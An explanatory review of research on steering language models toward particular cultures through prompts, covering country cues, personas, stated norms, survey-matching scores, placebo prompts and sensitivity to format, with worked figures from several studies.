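# The limits of prompting language models with cultural norms

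## What does it mean to prompt a model with cultural norms?

Norm prompting means placing cultural norms, or examples that show them, in a language model's prompt so that its answers fit a particular culture, without changing the model itself. A company that runs a chat assistant in Indonesia might add a line saying that people there do not open a present in front of the giver, hoping that the assistant's advice about birthdays will reflect this. Researchers do the same in experiments to test how well a model adapts to people whose habits differ from those it usually describes. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers on culture in language technology and counted over 70 that proposed a system using prompts in some way.

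### Models and prompts

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a sequence of words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, describes how developers build one in stages. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, whenever its predictions are wrong. Much of what the model can later produce about Indonesian birthday parties depends on what the training text contained. A low-resource culture is one that the training data contains little about.

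Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. If a user asks it what a host should do with a gift, it may well write a second question instead of an answer. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, and it makes a model far more likely to do what a prompt asks. This ability, called instruction following, includes meeting the prompt's constraints and using the right output format, as well as addressing the subject. For example, a model that writes a paragraph when the user asked for a single digit has followed only part of the instruction.

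A prompt is the text given to a model. Developers usually put standing instructions in a system prompt. *From Intent to AI Pipelines* (2026) describes the system prompt as governing the model's behaviour throughout an interaction, while a user's own prompts change with each task. An instruction-tuned model can also learn a fact or pattern from the prompt and use it in its answer. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt.

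Prompting is appealing partly because its effects are not permanent. In its guide for developers, Anthropic calls prompt engineering "far faster" than fine-tuning as a way to control a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning needs computing power and suitable training data, which does not exist for many tasks. Activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state as it runs to shift its answers, needs access to the model's internals, which companies with closed weights do not give outsiders. Prompting requires none of these. If the line about presents turns out to be wrong, the developer can delete it immediately.

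Model developers now treat local adaptation as part of their business. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI lists "reflecting cultural norms and values" among the things that make an assistant locally relevant, and describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula. OpenAI allows localization to affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. It does not say there whether it adapts the model through prompts or further training.

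### Norms, values and the country as a stand-in for culture

A cultural norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a situation, such as not opening a gift in front of the giver. A cultural value is a general priority, such as respect for elders, that several norms may express. A person can share a value and still break a norm that expresses it. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024), a test of how models judge etiquette from 75 countries, describes a dinner guest who empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. It links this case to the value of appreciating the host's effort, which the guest plainly shares. But the Egyptian norm is to leave a little food, so by that norm he behaved badly.

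Culture is harder to define. AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, cite Edward Tylor's 1871 definition, which includes knowledge, belief, art, morals, law, custom and any other habits that people acquire as members of a society. Few experiments could measure all of that. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, read 90 papers on the subject and found none that explicitly defined culture. The researchers had instead used proxies that were easier to observe: geographical region in 37 papers, language in 35 and both in 17.

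Country is the convenient choice for norm prompting because the sources are sorted by country. The World Values Survey, a long-running questionnaire study, draws national samples. The Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational site that supplied the norms for NormAd, publishes country profiles such as *Indonesian Culture*. Language is a less clear-cut label. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) gives two reasons for preferring region: English speakers do not share one set of values, and a model that does badly in a language may lack skill in that language rather than cultural knowledge.

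Naming a country still leaves out differences between groups within it. The general advice in the Indonesian profile is not to open gifts on the spot, but Chinese Indonesians may decline a gift two or three times before accepting it, Muslim Indonesians should not be given alcohol or pork, and Hindu Indonesians should not be given leather. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that borders are products of politics and history, and that tests assigning norms by country erase ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within each country. They also regard disagreement about norms as an ordinary part of cultural life, whereas many datasets treat it as noise and keep the majority's answer.

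Anthropologists draw a related distinction between thin description, which records from outside what people in a group do, and thick description, which includes their own account of why they do it. A one-line norm is a very thin description. It leaves out what an Indonesian host thinks would happen if a gift were unwrapped immediately, and a model may need that information to handle an unusual case.

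### Kinds of cultural prompt

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 short scenarios from the Cultural Atlas profiles for *The Culture Within*. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. Under the Indonesian norm, the host should set it aside and open it later. If the prompt contains nothing about culture, the model gives its default answer, and the defaults of the three models in this study leaned toward English-speaking countries.

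The table lists what a prompter could add. The country cue and the stated norm closely follow Arif and colleagues' wording, and the other rows are illustrations modelled on other experiments.

| Kind of prompt | Text added to the question | What the model still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Country cue | This interaction takes place in Indonesia. | The norm itself |
| Persona prompt | You are a married woman of 46 from Surabaya, Indonesia, with a secondary education. | The norm, and this person's attitude to it |
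| Stated value | It is important to avoid offending others. | Which action would offend |
| Stated norm | People do not open gifts immediately on receiving them. | The step from the rule to this party |
| Exemplars | Two or three Indonesian situations, each with the right answer. | The pattern that connects them |
| Retrieved cultural text | The etiquette page for Indonesia. | Which line on the page matters |
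| Instruction to reason | Consider how insiders and outsiders would see this, then answer. | Every fact about Indonesia |

A country cue carries almost no information about behaviour. When it works, it draws out what the model learned about the country in training. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, use the term "cultural prompting" for system prompts that try to move a model toward a chosen country's culture in this way. Writing the question in Indonesian is a similar cue.

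A persona prompt asks the model to answer as a person of a given background. AlKhamissi and colleagues specified region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and told the model to convince later readers that such a person had chosen the answer. This prompt gives much more detail than a country's name, though none of it concerns presents. It also changes the task from advising on what a host should do, as with the country cue, to predicting what one particular host would say.

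Prompts that state a value or a norm supply cultural content. Arif and colleagues attached no value to the Indonesian record. The value in the table doesn't by itself determine what a host should do, since a giver from Toronto might take offence if the host put the present away unopened. Rao and colleagues therefore pair the value with the country, so that the model has some way to work out which behaviour the value calls for. They point out that when the prompt states the norm, the model only has to check whether an action agrees with it. The same format can also state a false norm, such as a contradictory norm, which is the opposite of the one documented for the country. In this case, it would be that Indonesians open gifts immediately.

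Exemplars are worked questions and answers for the model to imitate, and their usefulness depends on how relevant they are to the question being asked. If the question is when to open a gift in Indonesia, an exemplar about a wedding present that stays wrapped comes close to stating the norm. An exemplar about passing food with the right hand also describes an Indonesian norm, but it is irrelevant to the question.

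Retrieved text comes from a search that runs when the user asks the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search can bring in norms that the developer never thought to write down, but it also brings in irrelevant text. For example, only one of the Cultural Atlas page's nine points on gifts concerns when to open them, and the page also gives advice on tipping, punctuality and where to keep one's hands at the table.

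The last row doesn't fit the order of the table, because an instruction to reason contains no facts about the culture. The best-known example is anthropological prompting, which AlKhamissi and colleagues introduced in 2024 and modeled on fieldwork. Their prompt first lists seven considerations, including the difference between insider ("emic") and outsider ("etic") perspectives, a person's socioeconomic background, personal experience, and the principle that no culture ranks above another. It then gives a persona and tells the model to write one paragraph of reasoning using these considerations before it picks an answer. For the Indonesian host, such a prompt can help only if the gift norm is already in the model's weights and the reasoning brings it out.

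### Four steps from the norm to the answer

To get the birthday case right for the right reason, a model must read the norm, accept it, judge that it applies, and act on it. These verbs are shorthand for things an experimenter can vary and observe. They do not imply that a model goes through four stages in order.

Reading fails when the model passes over the word "not" or misses the one relevant line in a retrieved page. If the prompt only names a country, there is no norm to read, and the model has to recall one. Acceptance fails when the model follows its default instead of the norm in the prompt, for example by advising the host to open the present at once although the prompt rules this out. More acceptance is not always better, though, because a model that accepts everything in the prompt will accept a contradictory norm too. To judge whether the norm applies, the model has to know the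 situation. The party may be in Jakarta while host and guest are both Canadian, or the guest may be begging the host to open the box. A model can do all of this and still fail to act on the norm, for example by reciting the rule correctly and then drafting a party speech in which the host unwraps the present.

All of these failures can produce the same sentence, "open it right away". Arif and colleagues discuss two of them, pointing out that researchers cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model lacked the knowledge or had it but something in the prompt overrode it. To tell the failures apart, researchers have to compare prompts or look inside the model.

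### Three ways of scoring

The oldest of the common methods compares a model's answers with those of real survey respondents. AlKhamissi and colleagues used 30 questions from the World Values Survey and 303 personas each for Egypt and the United States, with every persona matching a survey respondent. Their hard score is the share of answers in which the model picks the same option as that person. Their soft score gives partial credit for near misses on questions whose options form a scale. If the person chose option *y*, the model chose *ŷ* and the question has *n* options, the error is |*ŷ* − *y*| / (*n* − 1), and the score is one minus the average error. A model that picks 3 on a four-point scale where the person picked 2 scores 0 on the hard score and two thirds on the soft one.

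On GPT-3.5, with English prompts and the Egyptian survey, anthropological prompting raised the soft score from 0.483 to 0.510 and the hard score from 0.244 to 0.284, compared with a plain persona prompt. This was despite the plain prompt's advantage of using the majority of five answers rather than a single answer. But the plain prompt also forbade commentary, while the anthropological prompt required a paragraph of reasoning, so the reasoning may explain more of the gain than the anthropological content does. The scores are also low. Random guessing on a four-point scale gives a soft score between 0.50 and 0.67, depending on the true answer, although it gives a lower score on questions without a scale.

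Survey matching is also limited because the questions cover topics such as trust, religion, migration and politics. They measure opinions and values much better than norms of everyday behavior, such as what to do with a wrapped gift.

A forced-choice test comes closer to norms. Arif and colleagues offer two options, setting the gift aside or opening it right away, so guessing gets half of them right. Rao and colleagues describe what a character did and ask whether it was acceptable, with yes, no or neutral as possible answers. Such tests are easy to run and make the model's choice clear, but they already include the right behaviour, so the model only has to recognise it.

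In an open-ended test, the model writes its own advice and a judge, usually another language model, scores it. This is closer to what a user of a chat assistant would see, and it is harder for the model. Given only a country cue, the three models that Arif and colleagues tested picked the documented behaviour in 76 to 87% of forced choices but produced it in only 58 to 75% of their own answers. Some of that gap comes from answers that don't address the behaviour being tested. For example, "Thank the guest warmly" is sound advice in Indonesia, but it doesn't say whether to open the gift or set it aside. Steerability is how far a model's answers move toward a requested target. Measuring it with any of the three methods also requires the model's default answers, because a model that already advises setting the gift aside scores well without having moved.

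Scores for open-ended answers also depend on how accurate the judge is. Arif and colleagues used two judge models to sort answers into aligned, partially aligned and misaligned. The judges saw the documented norm but not the prompt given to the tested model. On a sample of 105 human annotations, the judges agreed with people about 86% of the time. When they erred, they were mostly too strict. The annotators agreed with 96% of the judges' "aligned" labels.

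## How far does naming a country move a model's answers?

Naming a country in the prompt usually changes a model's answers to value surveys and, on average, brings them closer to the answers of people who live there. The gain varies a lot, and for a sizeable minority of countries the prompt makes the match worse. Much of the evidence comes from persona prompts that specify only a nationality, such as "You are an average person from Iran".

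### Distances on a cultural map

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for much of the later work. The final version, published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024, covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and 107 countries and territories.

They used the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which positions each country using ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, on topics such as happiness, trust, the importance of God, abortion and national pride. Principal component analysis, a statistical method for compressing many related answers into a few scores, turns the answers into two coordinates. One runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values.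 Together they capture 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model can match a country's position on the map and still get individual questions wrong.

Each model answered the ten questions as "an average human being", and then again as an average human being born and living in each country. For every model except GPT-3, Tao and colleagues averaged the results over ten near-identical wordings. They then measured the straight-line distance on the map between the model (*m*) and the country's respondents (*c*):

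*d* = √((*x*ₘ − *x*꜀)² + (*y*ₘ − *y*꜀)²)

Naming the country cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought its answers closer to 71.0% of the countries. GPT-3's answers moved closer to a larger share, 80.4%, but its average distance fell only from 2.39 to 2.11. The share of countries for which a model's answers improve is therefore a poor measure of how much they improve.

Among GPT-4o's largest gains and losses, its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Geometry accounts for part of this contrast. Suppose a model's default lies at distance *g* from a country, and the prompt moves it by *s*, at an angle *θ* from the straight line to that country. The new distance is √(*g*² + *s*² − 2*gs* cos *θ*), which is smaller than *g* only if *s* is less than 2*g* cos *θ*. For Finland, any move longer than 0.40 makes the match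 worse, whatever its direction, and GPT-4o moved by at least 2.23. For Jordan, any move straight towards the country improves the match if it is shorter than 8.20.

When a country's values are already close to the model's default answers, naming the country can therefore bring the answers only slightly closer but can move them much further away. The distance grew for Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland, as it did for Finland. Taiwan's distance also grew, from 2.40 to 3.94, even though it did not start close, so GPT-4o must also have represented some places inaccurately.

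### A distance worked by hand

Luther and Brown used a different survey, the 2013 Values Survey Module developed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede and Michael Minkov. Its 24 questions yield six scales: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (roughly, valuing competition and achievement over care and quality of life), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. They gave each of eight models the survey 50 times without naming a country and 50 times for each of six countries, at the highest randomness setting.

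The distance score is the sum of the gaps on the six scales, ignoring their signs. The table shows the calculation for DeepSeek-V3 and China. The Chinese scores in the second column are inferred from the distances that Luther and Brown report, and are rounded.

| Scale | People in China | Default | Gap | Prompted as Chinese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 80 | 16.6 | 63.4 | 38.1 | 41.9 |
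| Individualism | 20 | 80.45 | 60.45 | 6.95 | 13.05 |
| Masculinity | 66 | 32.85 | 33.15 | 59.45 | 6.55 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 30 | 61.65 | 31.65 | 61.65 | 31.65 |
| Long-term orientation | 87.4 | 16.5 | 70.9 | 6.5 | 80.9 |
| Indulgence | 23.7 | 78.05 | 54.35 | 38.85 | 15.15 |
| **Total** | | | **313.9** | | **189.2** |

The totals match the published 313.94 and 189.24 apart from rounding. DeepSeek-V3's scores moved much closer to China's overall, mainly on individualism and indulgence. But uncertainty avoidance did not change, and long-term orientation moved ten points in the wrong direction.

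These numbers are less precise than they look. Each scale combines the average answers to four questions and multiplies the differences by 25 to 40, so a one-step change in a model's average answer to a single five-point question moves the scale by 25 to 40 points. DeepSeek-V3's gain of 125 points could come from one-step changes on four questions. Survey answers can also shift with changes in wording unrelated to culture. Luther and Brown found that one or two questions produced most of the differences on each scale.

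### What the totals hide

Naming the country reduced the total distance to all six countries for seven of the eight models. The percentages below are relative to the total without a country in the prompt. Luther and Brown divide by the total with the country prompt instead, so their percentages differ.

| Model | Total, no country | Total, country named | Change | Countries that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
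| Mistral Large | 1,234.15 | 931.33 | −24.5% | 0 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,037.01 | 792.42 | −23.6% | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 1,173.81 | 1,005.85 | −14.3% | 1 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,214.70 | 1,049.50 | −13.6% | 3 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,010.67 | 896.37 | −11.3% | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-4 | 710.48 | 668.39 | −5.9% | 3 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,014.61 | 978.25 | −3.6% | 2 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 699.03 | 961.95 | +37.6% | 5 of 6 |

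In 17 of the 48 combinations of model and country, naming the country moved the model's answers further from that country's. GPT-4.1's total distance fell slightly because it moved closer to the United States, Japan, India and China, but its distance from Iran rose from 131.4 to 198.0, and from France from 154.5 to 214.3. A developer who looked only at the total would wrongly expect naming Iran to help slightly.

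Totals by country conceal just as much, because models can move in opposite directions. Summed over the eight models, the distance to Iran rose by only about 3.5%, but Mistral Large's distance roughly halved, from 205.9 to 104.4, while Llama 3.1's doubled, from 67.6 to 136.4. Five of the eight models moved farther from Iran.

Naming a country in the prompt reduced the total distance between the models' answers and those of people in that country by between 13% and 22% for the United States, India, Japan and China, but increased it by 13.6% for France. When the prompt named France, every model's answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of the French, by 72 points on average. The models' answers were still far from those of people in China and Japan, and neither of the two Chinese models in the study came within 180 points of China.

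### Moving without coming closer

GPT-5's answers for Iran moved by about 300 points in total across the six scales, but their distance from Iranian respondents barely changed, going from 201.6 to 202.7. On power distance, GPT-5 went from 14 to 101, overshooting the Iranian score of 58 by almost as much as it had fallen short. Indulgence dropped from 84 to 1, past the Iranian score of 40. Long-term orientation rose from 36.5 to 76.5, away from the Iranian score of about 14. The new answers fit an exaggerated idea of a hierarchical, austere country better than they fit the survey.

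*Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), Rajesh's senior thesis at Princeton, tested eight models on eight countries using the Inglehart–Welzel map. Naming a country often brought a model's answers closer to that country's position on the map, but the effect varied widely across models and countries, and answers that ended up closer had not always moved in the right direction. Answers can move straight toward a country but overshoot so much that they end up farther away, or move at an angle and still end up slightly closer. Personal names, tested as a weaker hint of a person's background, also influenced the answers, but less reliably than naming the country did.

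Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put numbers on the difference between movement and improvement. They gave 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, in seven languages and for 13 countries. If *B* is the model's answer to the plain English question, *R* its answer to the new prompt and *H* the distribution of human answers, then:

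shift = *d*(*R*, *B*)

gain = *d*(*B*, *H*) − *d*(*R*, *H*)

All distances run from 0 to 1. When the prompt asked GPT-5.4 to answer as if it came from the country, its answers moved by 0.193 but ended up only 0.031 closer to the country's, closing about 9% of the original gap. The gap could never close completely, because the test compares the model's single answer with the differing answers of a population, but most of the movement still didn't bring the model closer to that population.

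The gains came mostly where countries differ in well-known ways. Even with the most successful wording, GPT-5.4 gained 0.187 on questions about religion and science but did poorly on trust in institutions, where it greatly overstated Indians' trust and failed to reproduce the high trust that Chinese respondents report. Britain, Canada and the United States gained little or nothing, which fits the geometry of the Finnish case.

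The effect of personas also varies by model. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested models with questions about personal choices and norms in short scenarios. Personas brought the response rates of Qwen and OLMo models closer to people's but moved those of GPT, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek further away.

### Steering by the language of the prompt

A prompter can also ask the question in a country's language without naming the country. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested this with eight models and ten countries, using official translations of 144 World Values Survey questions. They asked each model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option, then compared the estimates with the real figures.

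The score is based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. Suppose 60% of people choose option 1 on a four-point scale and 40% choose option 2, while the model always chooses option 1. Then 40% of the answers must move one step out of a possible three, and the score is 1 − 0.4/3, or 0.87. Scores tend to be high, so small differences matter.

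For China, the average score across the models was 0.812 in English with no country named. Asking in Chinese raised it to 0.837, and an English persona prompt raised it to 0.836. Using both raised it to 0.859, which removes a quarter of the original error. Translation helped in over 82% of 240 comparisons, which covered prompts with no country, with a persona and with real survey results as exemplars. The benefit was smaller for Spanish-speaking countries. In Uruguay the average rose only from 0.863 to 0.864. Liu and colleagues suggest that Spanish prompts draw out the average opinion of Spanish speakers instead of the opinion of one country.

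Wedgwood and colleagues found much smaller gains from language alone, between −0.034 and +0.012, with three of the four models getting slightly worse. Differences in design could explain this. Liu and colleagues chose countries where the survey used a single language, and compared each with its own population. Wedgwood and colleagues compared a language prompt with everyone who took the survey in that language, which for Arabic means people in several countries. They also collected one answer per question, while Liu and colleagues collected a distribution. Prompting in a country's language seems useful in addition to naming the country, particularly where the language is spoken mostly in that country, but it seems a poor substitute for naming it.

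### How much better can the prompt get?

Some of the failures might come from clumsy prompts. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested this with DSPy, software that searches for good prompts automatically. One model proposes instructions, the target model answers the ten map questions under each one, and the software keeps the instruction that gives the smallest average distance. Eren and colleagues tuned the prompts on 80% of the countries and tested them on the rest, rotating until every country had been in the test set.

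They compared two search methods, each with a small and a large model proposing the instructions. The table gives the average distances for the combination of method and model that did best overall, and for the hand-written line "You are a citizen of [country]".

| Model | No country | Hand-written prompt | Machine-tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.217 | 0.973 | 1.350 |
| Llama 4 | 2.819 | 2.006 | 0.818 |
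| Gemma 3 27B | 3.085 | 2.008 | 1.499 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.789 | 1.688 | 1.369 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.153 | 1.778 | 1.364 |

Tuning the prompt more than halved the remaining distance for Llama 4 and cut it by about a fifth to a quarter for Gemma and the two GPT-OSS models. For Llama 3.3, the simple hand-written prompt worked better than any the search produced. Of the 20 combinations of search method, proposing model and target model, 12 gave a larger average distance than the hand-written prompt, although some of the differences were tiny. The search needs a capable model to propose instructions and survey data to score them. The tuned prompts were tested on new countries but with the same ten questions, so the gains may not carry over to other questions, let alone to open-ended advice.

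Asking a model to predict how someone would answer, instead of asking it to role-play that person, can also help. Wedgwood and colleagues tried the wording "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" GPT-5.4's gain rose from 0.031 to 0.073, and this wording also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. It made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini's score excludes the 21% of questions for which it gave no usable answer.

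The best results so far come from newer models and a prompt of this predictive kind. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash what percentage of adults in each of 40 countries would choose each answer to the map questions. With no country named, the models' average distances ranged from 0.49 to 0.62. Naming the country reduced them to between 0.153 for Gemini and 0.238 for Qwen. This map uses a different scale from Tao and colleagues' map, so only the percentage reductions are comparable. These were 61 to 71% here, against 35% for GPT-4o. Better models and the request for percentages could both have contributed, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

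A much larger share of the movement also brought the answers closer to the target than Wedgwood and colleagues found. Naming the country moved the answers by 0.39 to 0.55 and brought them 0.32 to 0.38 closer. But a map position averages several questions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

The error still varied widely between countries, averaging 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand. Four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia. Three of the four models still placed countries too far toward self-expression values, the direction in which the older GPT models leaned by default. The answers also tended to be out of date. The survey round that best matched a model's answers for a country was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest round, and adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt did not bring the answers any closer.

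## Are the shifts cultural, or would any change to the prompt cause them?

Naming a country in the prompt changes a model's answers, but so can mentioning a house number, reversing the list of options or using a friendlier tone. If an irrelevant change shifts the answers just as much, the shift after a cultural prompt may have nothing to do with culture. This was a serious problem for several models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models' answers do shift toward those of people in the named country, although irrelevant changes still affect them.

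### Placebo prompts

Drug trials face a similar problem because some patients improve after taking a pill with no active ingredient. Researchers therefore give some patients a placebo and credit the drug only with the improvement beyond what the placebo group shows. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to cultural prompts.

They wrote prompts using nine kinds of cue. Four were clearly linked to culture: country, personal name, favourite food and the word for a relative. The other five were placebos: a disease, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number. Each kind had 30 versions. One prompt might describe a person from Japan, and another a person whose house number is 44.

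The models then answered 50 questions from each of four datasets. Answers should depend on culture for EtiCor, which covers regional etiquette, and for CALI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another and has separate answers for the United States and India. Culture should not affect answers to the science questions from MMLU or the everyday moral judgements from ETHICS. If a model handled the cues sensibly, its answers would vary most when the prompt combined a cultural cue with a cultural question, and hardly at all otherwise.

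To measure this, Mukherjee and colleagues asked the model each question in five wordings for each of 30 cues. They counted how often it chose each option under each cue, then took the variance of those counts across the cues. If the model answers "acceptable" in all five wordings for half the cues and in none for the other half, the variance is 6.25. If the count is the same for every cue, the variance is zero. A model that chose "acceptable" at random half the time would score about 1.25, so the measure also picks up random variation that the cues didn't cause.

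Llama 3, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied about as much with the placebos as with the cultural cues. On the science questions, some cues changed 15 of Llama's 50 answers. Naming India changed 7 and mentioning biryani changed 14, although both cues suggest India. Another question was whether it is acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses. When the prompt mentioned a learner of the programming language Groovy, Llama judged the sentence's grammar and answered "acceptable". With Java, it treated the question as a moral one and answered "non-acceptable".

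Unlike the other models, GPT-4 changed its answers mostly where it should have, and it changed them least overall. Its answers did vary on ETHICS, but many of those questions turned out to be dilemmas that cultures could resolve differently.

The measure captures how much answers vary but not whether they vary in the right direction, so it can't distinguish a correct adjustment for Morocco from a random change. The Llama and Mistral models were also small, and they followed the answer format so poorly that GPT-3.5 had to extract their final answers. Mukherjee and colleagues are more cautious in their EMNLP conference abstract than in their preprint. They limit their doubt to models that are unstable when arbitrary cues appear in the prompt, and no longer extend it to prompting as a way to align models with a culture.

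Later studies confirmed that cues for the same group are not interchangeable. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), different cues for one group led to different average outcomes. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports correlations above 0.98 between cues on a salary task, but only because the cues had little effect there. The correlations were lower on the other tasks.

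The placebo result is more disputed. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how offensive or polite texts were on a five-point scale. Some prompts gave the rater's gender, race, age, occupation and education, and others gave placebo details (a height, star sign, house number and favourite colour). The demographic details changed the ratings by 0.16 to 0.25 points on average, and some placebo details changed them by more. But the specific star sign or height made little difference, while the effect of the demographic details depended on the group. For example, GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings changed by 0.29 points for a non-binary rater and 0.18 for a man.

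Schäfer and colleagues conclude that demographic prompts have a systematic effect, contrary to the earlier study, but their evidence is weak. They ran each experiment once and did not test whether the differences between groups were statistically significant. Claude's ratings also changed by the same amount, 0.17, for the non-binary rater and the man.

Cultural cues can also change answers that should not depend on culture. In *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026), adding a cultural identity and context to exam questions lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by about five or six percentage points, although the drop was not statistically reliable for every group. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, was more stable. Some wrong answers attributed the patient's condition to a diet or lifestyle that the question never mentioned. The content of the cue clearly mattered, not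 just the change to the prompt, but the model applied that content where it was irrelevant.

### Random country labels

A better test measures the direction of the change. In *Signal or Spurious Cue?*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models ten survey answers from an anonymous person and asked them to predict that person's answers to other questions, with a probability for each option. The prompt named no country, the country where the survey took place, or one of six countries drawn at random. One version of the random prompt said that the country was random and unrelated to the person.

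Suppose 60% of people in the named country have signed a petition, while the average for the six countries is 40%. A forecast that moves the full 20 points toward "yes" scores 1, and any move away from "yes" scores below zero. If country names acted only as placebos, the average score would be close to zero. Forecasts with random countries averaged 0.214, equivalent to a shift of about four points in this example. The average was the same to three decimal places whether or not the model was told that the country was random.

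The next table gives the results with that disclosure. The error is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and the person's actual answer, and runs from 0 to 2. The true country reduced the error by 0.040 on average, the same reduction as raising the probability of the right answer to a yes-or-no question from 70% to about 73.5%.

| Model | Movement toward a random country | Error removed by the true country | Error added by a random country |
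|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.363 | 0.061 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.323 | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.147 | 0.034 | 0.004 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.093 | 0.042 | −0.013 |

This is good evidence that naming a country has a specifically cultural effect on current models. However, the size of the effect is a poor guide to its value. Qwen's forecasts moved more than three times as far as DeepSeek's but improved less when the prompt named the true country, and Qwen was the only model whose forecasts were clearly made worse by naming a random country.

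The main results come from 72 people and seven questions. Lyu and colleagues chose those questions because knowing someone's country helps predict the answers. The gains would probably be smaller on questions where countries differ less.

The same models were still sensitive to format. In side tests, repeating the same prompt shifted an average of 4.1 percentage points of probability from one option to another. Reversing the order of the options shifted 12.0 points, and changing the other questions in the batch shifted 11.7. These figures are not comparable to the 0.214, because they include movement in any direction and come from different sets of people and questions.

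### Format changes and national differences

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, made the broadest case against survey-based cultural tests. They argue that such tests assume three things: that the result reflects the model rather than the test's format (stability), that matching a culture on some issues predicts matching it on others (extrapolability), and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture (steerability). They tested each assumption on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all from 2024.

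The stability test used 180 four-option questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from many countries, and kept 15 of those countries. It changed the format by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. The format changes often had a larger effect than this.

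That benchmark is fairly easy to exceed. One step on a four-option question is 0.333, so a model reaches an average shift of 0.114 by moving one step on about a third of the questions. National averages combine many people's answers and can differ by much less than a step. A model that changes a third of its answers when the options are reordered is unreliable, but its answers have not necessarily shifted from one country's outlook to another's.

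Khan and colleagues also tested preferences indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters into pairs that expressed opposite ends of each of Hofstede's six scales, and the five models rated the letters. On a scale from −1 to 1, asking for reasons changed the preference between long-term and short-term letters by 0.770, but the preference on power distance by only 0.015. Giving the model the role of a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant also shifted the preference on long-term orientation, by 0.367. Khan and colleagues intended these roles to be neutral, but only the manager worked for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", which could easily favour a letter about long-term goals.

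The set of options can determine whether a bias appears. Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality, based on forced-choice questions. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving people from 11 countries, and it favored some countries over others only when "no preference" was not an option. When that option was available, GPT-4o chose it every time. Neither format is obviously right, since a neutral option can hide a slight preference and a forced choice can exaggerate it.

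The evidence on extrapolability is harder to interpret. The models answered Hofstede's survey for 65 countries, and Khan and colleagues grouped the countries by their scores on all six scales, then by every smaller set of scales. Groups based on only one or two scales matched the six-scale groups little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the problem isn't specific to the models. The result is mainly a reason not to judge a model's match with a culture from one or two scales. Each model answered for only 13 of the countries, so the groups may partly reflect which model answered.

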